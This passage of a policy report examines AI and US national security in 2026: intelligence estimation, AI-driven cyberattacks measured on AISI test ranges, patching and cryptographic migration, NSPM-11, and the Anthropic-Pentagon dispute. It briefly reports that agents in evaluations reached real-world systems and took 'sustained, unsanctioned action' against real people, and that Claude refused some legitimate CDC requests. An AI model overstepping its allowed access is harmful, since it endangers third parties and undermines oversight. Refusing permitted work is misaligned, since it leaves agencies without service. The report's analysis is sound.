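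Selective reporting can do even more damage. An agency that watches 20 independent signs of this quality should expect two to appear even when there is no programme. If a briefing mentions only those two, a programme will look 80 per cent likely to the president. The 18 missing signs make a programme extremely unlikely, since a real one should have produced about 12 of the 20.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. An official who began at 2 per cent would reach only 42 per cent after two independent signs, so two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to act. Concealment adds to the difficulty, because if a rival hides its work so well that a sign appears only 20 per cent of the time, seeing no sign lowers the original 10 per cent estimate only to 9 per cent.

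### Missing a breakthrough, or imagining one

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. Analysts had relied partly on guesses about Soviet uranium supplies and had underestimated how much spies had helped. An estimate of China's AI capabilities based only on legal chip imports could be wrong for similar reasons.

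The United States found out quickly about the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 because it was already monitoring for one, and a weather plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion. A new AI model leaves no fallout, so officials might learn of a breakthrough only when someone used it against them. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* identifies a related failure, in which policymakers see a trend coming but don't plan for its most difficult consequences.

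The opposite error, overestimating a foreign weapons programme, led the United States and its allies to invade Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose claims filled around a hundred reports that readers could mistake for separate pieces of evidence. After the invasion, searchers found no active biological or nuclear weapons programme.

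How probable it must be that the programme is real before acting makes sense depends on the possible gains and losses. If acting brings a benefit B when the programme is real and a loss C whether it is real or not, then acting makes sense when the probability exceeds C/B. Fixing hospital networks might involve a loss of 1 unit and prevent a loss of 10, so any probability above 10 per cent would be enough. Sabotaging a rival's data centre might bring the same benefit but carry a risk of war equivalent to a loss of 9 units. The probability would then have to exceed 90 per cent, and two independent signs in the earlier example would not raise it that high.

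### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

RAND's collection includes differing views on when these errors are most likely to cause a conflict. Kreps thinks the worst period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell who is close. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions.

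Brundage thinks the speed of the competition is the problem. In 2023 companies sometimes held new models back for months, but by 2025 outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects similar pressure on governments. In the worst case, opposing automated military systems could react to each other and start a war before anyone understood what was happening.

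The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how large their rivals' training runs are and how well their models perform, and most of the stabilising effect comes from that openness. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe, and would leave analysts less time to check whether a second sign was independent. Competition also gives each side a reason to hide its progress, because a country that opened up alone could lose its lead. On present evidence, Brundage has the stronger case. Ambiguity would also continue after AGI arrived, since rivals would still need to know how good it was and how many copies its owner could run.

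In a paper, James Fearon questions whether coming second would be such a disaster. Fearon argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because it would have to destroy all of the defender's weapons at once in an untested attack. The defender could move weapons, use decoys or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, a government that misses a rival's breakthrough still has time to respond, and has much less reason to strike on a 40 per cent warning. The argument is weaker if the AI could manipulate the people in charge of the weapons. Fearon admits having no good answer to that, but doubts that nuclear war would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

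Mueller replies, in line with Mitre's warning about perceptions, that a government might attack anyway if it wrongly expected a rival's AGI to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. American companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because bold claims attract investors.

A RAND game described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) supports Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Without those procedures, officials might not check whether two alarming reports came from the same informant.

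Some strategists want great powers to restrain each other by threatening to attack AI projects that go too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The objection is strong, because governments would have to detect a dangerous project reliably, and be right about it, before they struck.

Resilience does not depend on a correct warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. A country that did this would suffer less if its intelligence agencies missed a foreign breakthrough. It would also feel less pressure to attack because of a false report of one.

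## Defending networks against a sudden rise in attack ability

Strengthening computer networks is one form of resilience, and in 2026 governments faced a real test of how quickly they could do it. In April, a model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By November, two models could break into a test network that security specialists had designed to resist them.

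### Claude Mythos Preview and the warnings of June

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected companies access, and within weeks users had uncovered thousands of critical bugs, as reported in TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*.

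On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Rudd leads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command.

This account is second-hand. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed it or named the systems. TechRadar, drawing on an Associated Press report, wrote that US officials had since described a controlled exercise in which Mythos found flaws quickly but did not exploit them.

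Finding a flaw is easier than breaking in, because an attacker may need several flaws to reach anything secret. The testers may also have given Mythos access that an outsider would lack, since classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. The officials' version is still worrying, because it means earlier inspections missed flaws that a model could find in hours. But it also means the NSA learned of them in an exercise and could start fixing them.

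The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned the same month that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Six days later the US agency CISA said it had responded to numerous such incidents, including some at federal agencies.

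Reuters also surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches in October 2026 than in October 2025 or the rest of 2026, according to *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Security firms profit from alarm, and the surveyed firms used different baselines, but they and both agencies all report an increase.

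So the Five Eyes were right to give a timeline of months. However, the attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, rather than anything like Mythos. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for a model to find. AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

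| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security tools but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The systems also lacked patches from September onwards, and one built-in Windows protection was off, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

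Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them.

The $168 covers only the use of the model. It leaves out the cost of getting a model without safeguards, gaining a first foothold and profiting from the break-in. It also comes from a network where every attempt succeeded. If a share p of attempts on real networks succeeded, and failures cost as much as successes, then

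average cost per break-in = $168 / p

At a 10 per cent success rate, each successful break-in would cost $1,680, and at 1 per cent it would cost $16,800. Even the higher figure is small compared with a large ransom, so the cost of running a model is unlikely to deter serious criminals. Detection is a bigger obstacle, because a company with staff monitoring its network has 15 hours to notice a typical attack, and an intruder who loses access has to start again.

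The test is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. Even on Zero Energy, a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 39 per cent of hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones.

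The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below the government's basic security standards. It warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone acts on it in time.

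### Whether the rise was sudden

Zero Energy, a cyber test, took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the test to last much longer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

*The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, argued that models such as Mythos were in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. AISI's estimates make this harder to accept. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80 per cent reliability, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's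 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second about 5.9 times. An agency that based its 2026 plans on the November figure would therefore have prepared for less than half the growth implied three months later, so even smooth progress would have seemed to it like a sudden jump in capability.

### The defensive procedure

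**Early access.** Defenders need to use a new model before attackers have one as good. In July AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* pointed out that the shorter lag gives defenders less time, because users can easily bypass open models' safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so at the lag AISI measured, a similar open model could appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. But AISI cautioned that the measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

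OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, and monitors how they use it. Such models need close control even when the user is honest. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

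**Finding and ranking flaws.** After a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS went well, British officials extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. With so many results, deciding what to fix first becomes a large part of the work. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

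Defenders can rank flaws by multiplying the chance that someone will exploit each one by the harm it would do, then dividing by the hours needed to fix it. If a flaw has a 30 per cent chance of causing £1 million of damage and takes ten hours to fix, fixing it prevents £30,000 of expected damage per hour of work. Another flaw with only a 2 per cent chance of causing £10 million of damage should come first if it takes two hours to fix, because that prevents £100,000 per hour.

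**Patching.** The NCSC wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. Suppose attackers have a chance q each day of breaking into a machine with a known flaw. After d days, the chance that they have succeeded is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^d

If attackers have a 5 per cent chance each day (q) of exploiting an unpatched flaw, waiting 30 days to patch gives them a 79 per cent chance of success, and waiting three days gives them a 14 per cent chance. If AI tools raise q to 20 per cent, a three-day wait gives them a 49 per cent chance, and the owner has to patch within about 12 hours to reduce it to 11 per cent. A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect, so fast patching requires automatic tests and a way to undo the change.

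Factories, water companies and power stations run control systems that they can't stop every few days to update. Ampyx Cyber cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems reachable from the internet. It recommends putting them behind a single, closely managed entry point, because owners who can't control the patching schedule can still control the systems' exposure. The NCSC similarly advises owners of any old internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor to plan to replace or remove it, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

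The last step is to replace weak cryptography, which takes longer than fixing an ordinary flaw because the devices at both ends of a connection have to change.

### What Executive Order 14409 required

Section 2 of the June executive order covers most of this procedure. The order came about two months after Mythos appeared and gave agencies another 30 days for the main tasks.

| Task due by 2 July 2026 | Lead | What the text requires |
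|---|---|---|
| National security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | "Prioritize" their defence |
| Pentagon systems | Secretary of War | "Prioritize" their defence |
| Civilian federal networks | CISA | Release binding directives and other guidance |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | Form it with willing companies |
| Grants for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether any existing money is available |

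CISA's task also includes helping agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. This help could reach defenders that the early-access programmes miss. However, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the expanded help to states and local authorities.

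The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. Coordination becomes more important as more organisations scan the same software with similar models. Without it, a few volunteers who maintain a widely used program might receive the same report from five companies while nobody looks at another program.

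There is little public evidence about whether agencies met these deadlines, and the order doesn't require them to publish their progress. Some of the tasks are so vague that an agency could meet its deadline without making any network safer. A memo declaring cyber defence a priority might satisfy the first two tasks, and the budget office could complete its task by finding that no money was available.

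The tasks given to CISA and the Treasury are easier to check. CISA has issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which uses four questions, including whether a system is exposed to the internet, to decide which flaws are most urgent. The order called for this kind of instruction, but the directive alone doesn't show that CISA finished everything due by 2 July. A week after the Treasury's deadline, the Congressional Research Service still described the clearinghouse as a plan.

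CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that Congress pay important non-profit organisations to find and patch flaws, and that the government release some defensive tools as open source. It also recommends that officials work with AI companies on a minimum security standard for the software that federal agencies buy. The standard could have the widest effect of these proposals, because a supplier that fixes its product for the government will usually sell the same version to everyone else.

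### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said they had told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

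Officials in at least two countries, and the operators of the most sensitive US networks, had some warning before the companies' announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged those operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The United States had also briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

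This order of disclosure keeps the methods from attackers while defenders prepare, but it also makes preparing harder, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak cannot replace that one first. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That rules out one of the worst possibilities, but most organisations still don't know which algorithms are affected. Hostile services now know that there are weaknesses to find. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, others with similar models may be able to do so too.

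The companies moved up their own switch to the new standards, which would now happen in the first half of 2027, at most seven months away. Governments had been working to much later dates. A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the goal for reducing most of the risk from quantum computers to federal systems, and the NCSC's 2025 timetable for British organisations also ended in 2035. Many ministries couldn't match the companies' schedule even with enough money, because they depend on old equipment and on foreign partners who would also have to switch.

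The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule shows why an early start matters. If information must stay secret for x years, replacing the old cryptography takes y years, and an attacker will be able to break it in z years, then the owner has a problem whenever

x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and its migration to new cryptography takes four. The old cryptography has to hold for 14 years, because an enemy can record a message sent on the last day before the switch and decrypt it later. If AI helps the enemy break the old cryptography in five years, the ministry can't protect the messages already recorded. But if it finishes migrating in one year instead of four, it will protect three more years of messages.

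The replacement cryptography must also be secure. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new standards, including a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the two main US standards but would probably improve, and advised organisations to continue migrating. NIST said it remained confident in its standards. The sensible course is to migrate now but build systems that can change algorithms again without new hardware.

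### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In the short run, attackers have the advantage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that they can hand more of their work to AI because they can easily tell when it succeeds (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often have no easy way to tell whether their work has succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down a working system, so a person has to approve it and take responsibility. The rise in attacks since September fits this argument, though better detection might explain some of it.

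The NCSC's annual review nevertheless predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also search their software for flaws before releasing it. If both sides use the same model and it tends to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first and fixes every flaw the model finds leaves the attacker very few to exploit.

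A defender who fixes most of a program's flaws can still leave enough for an attacker to get in. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender finds and fixes 80. An attacker whose search was equally good but completely independent would find about 16 of the remaining 20, and might need only one. Defenders therefore gain most if they search again with each new model, use several different models, and design networks so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole network.

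The two NCSC views are compatible if defenders, who adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, need time to use their advantage. On the present evidence, 2027 looks particularly dangerous because open models may match today's best hackers before many organisations have caught up.

Britain is trying to shorten this period. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Chismon warns organisations not to wait for automated defence, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe enough to rely on. The government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. This would shift some of the cost to the firms best placed to fix the flaws, but it wouldn't help a water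 company whose supplier has gone out of business. Such a company can isolate its old controllers this month but will need money to replace them.

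## Bringing frontier AI and expert staff into security agencies

A security agency can't do much to help that water company, or judge a developer's claims, if its staff have never worked with a frontier model. People who use a model every day learn things that test scores don't show, such as which questions it answers confidently but wrongly and how often it goes beyond its instructions. An analyst who has used a coding agent for six months has a fair idea of what a foreign service could do with one.

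Competition is another reason to adopt AI. The Biden White House (2024) warned in NSM-25, its memorandum on AI and national security, that a government that failed to act "with responsible speed" risked losing ground to strategic competitors. The Trump administration has since scrapped the memorandum but agrees on this point.

Secure adoption can be slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work. At the growth rate METR has measured, the time horizon of the best models rises 32-fold in 18 months. Only new suppliers face the full delay, because a company that already has clearance can supply newer models sooner. Agencies therefore have to start clearing alternative suppliers well before they need them.

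Hurried adoption creates other problems. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), which means that a model does not reliably do what its developers and operators intend. He has also told the Army to put AI into command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, which warns against going too fast without safeguards.

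Suppose a model summarises 10,000 intercepted messages a day and gets 1 per cent of them seriously wrong. Comparing every summary with the original would use up most of the time the model saved. If staff check one in 20 at random, they catch about five of the day's 100 errors, and commanders may act on the other 95. Staff could do much better by checking the kinds of message the model tends to misread, but they would first have to test the model to find out which kinds those are.

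### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, tells agencies to buy the most advanced models from several vendors and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national-security staff. Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source products where possible, but may build their own where security or mission needs rule those out.

Apart from the partnerships to protect developers' technology, the main tasks with deadlines were these:

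| Due in 2026 | Task | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, budget office |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing sites and a test range | President's science adviser, budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
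| 3 October | Speed up buying from several vendors | Secretary of War, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Start sharing data and models between agencies | Director of National Intelligence, War, Energy, NSA |
| 3 October | Set baseline security practices for AI | Director of National Intelligence, War, NSA |
| 3 October | Submit common testing methods | NSA, Director of National Intelligence |
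| 3 October | Train staff to use AI | Director of National Intelligence, War |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside experts | Office of Personnel Management |

Agencies need the computing sites because they can't send secret files to an ordinary commercial service. The AI chips have to be inside buildings and networks that meet the agencies' security rules. Shortages of such computing already delay or end government AI projects, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief from a think tank close to the administration. The test range would let officials try models on national-security tasks. Under the memorandum, both the sites and the range depend on funding from Congress.

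Shared testing methods could save scarce specialists a lot of work. If five agencies each spent three months evaluating the same model, they would use 15 months of test-team time. With a shared method, one agency could run the basic tests and the others could test only what is specific to their own missions.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that any of the ten tasks is complete. Neither the updated weapons directive nor the start of the expert reserve appears to have been publicly announced. This is weak evidence about the other tasks, because the memorandum doesn't call for a public progress report and requires White House officials to review some documents before publication. The Pentagon introduced rules for AI-assisted software development on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but this wasn't one of the memorandum's tasks.

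The deadlines also fit badly with those Congress set. The defence law of December 2025 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, eight months after the deadline for faster buying, and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues, who work on AI law, point out that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research or testing. The definition could therefore exclude the department's most powerful model if, for example, only 50 people in one intelligence unit used it.

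The same law required the Pentagon to set up its committee on AGI by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June no public document showed whether it had. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January.

### The rule that no vendor may disable a system

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which a mission depends. The effect of this requirement depends on where the model runs. If soldiers send queries to a company's own servers, the company can cut them off in seconds. A contract could forbid this and allow the government to sue, but the company would still be able to do it. If the government runs its own copy of the model's weights, the company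 can't cut off access unless someone has built in a way to do so.

A model can also refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company stepping in. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which is more restrictive than the government version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Even a few days of refusals could be serious during an outbreak or a battle, so agencies need to test a model on their real tasks before they rely on it.

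The rule can delay safety fixes, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it has already delivered can't change that model without the government's approval. This is a sensible default in wartime, but it requires someone in the agency who can understand the developer's warning within hours and decide whether to keep using the model.

Buying from several vendors also protects an agency, provided it has already installed and tested the alternatives on the same network. A second contract helps little if the replacement still needs months of security checks. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. An agency with only one working supplier would probably need such an exception.

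### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but its no-disable rule closely matches a fear that Pentagon officials had raised about the company three months earlier.

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance with these terms in place and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

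That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before Claude joined its new AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He said that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

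Hegseth objected to a company having any "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained that an executive had questioned Claude's use in a past operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

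The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed about who should have the final say, not about a planned operation.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no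 military contractor could do business with the company.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, under two different procurement laws, and got opposite results.

On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The law at issue lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers to prevent an "adversary" from sabotaging a system, and the court held that it did not apply to Anthropic. The court said the government could choose another vendor but could not impose penalties this broad.

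Anthropic answered the allegation of a switch with unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, or see the questions that staff asked it. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

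The federal appeals court in Washington sided instead with Hegseth, two to one, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the second law and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had stressed that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box".

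The California court rejected the wider bans, but the appeals court left the Pentagon free to keep Anthropic out of military contracts. That exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court earlier in the case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

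The result may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

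Anthropic has a much stronger case on sabotage, because nobody has shown how it could have done what Michael feared. The appeals judges' worry about unpredictability is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier developer, so it can't by itself justify excluding just one. The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to interpret its terms of service, even if the company has no technical means of enforcing them. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by not renewing the contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easy.

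The dispute also shows what happens when an agency suddenly loses a supplier. Within a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies cut off access to Claude, while the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and news reports soon said that the NSA was deploying it. The model later helped the government find flaws in classified systems, although the government had recently declared Anthropic a danger to those systems.

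### The safeguards that NSPM-11 removed

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, which prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses requiring extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, objects that the new memorandum requires agencies to respect constitutional rights without a comparable framework explaining how. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

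The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting these rights and orders a new governance policy for national security systems. That policy could restore some of the old safeguards. But the memorandum sets no minimum for what the policy must prohibit, so EPIC is right that NSPM-11 itself replaced specific limits with general promises. General promises are particularly weak when an officer must decide quickly whether a certain use is allowed and may have no time to consult a lawyer.

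Some limits on weapons remain in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the policy that NSPM-11 told Hegseth to update. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, a commander could assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets, without a person approving every shot. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development, and a slightly different group of three before its use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days and give its reasons. The update could loosen or tighten any of these rules except the duty to notify Congress, which is in statute.

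### Too few people who understand the technology

Every part of this programme needs people who can judge whether a test is good, and the government is short of them. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concluded that federal agencies had too few AI security specialists to respond to a national-security crisis, and no way to bring in outsiders fast enough. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter.

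By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The finding comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, as reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The count predates NSPM-11, so it doesn't measure the memorandum's effect, but it dates from the month when Hegseth was demanding that Anthropic leave questions of lawful use to the Pentagon. Even with all ten posts filled, the office would be very small for a department with nearly three million military and civilian staff.

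The government has also lost people who already had the right skills. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the former US Digital Service, a White House technology team, rather than help with the administration's cuts. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software group. By mid-2025, CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce. Not all of these people were AI specialists, but many knew how to get new technology working inside government, and the adoption programme needs that knowledge. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary on Federal News Network, called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

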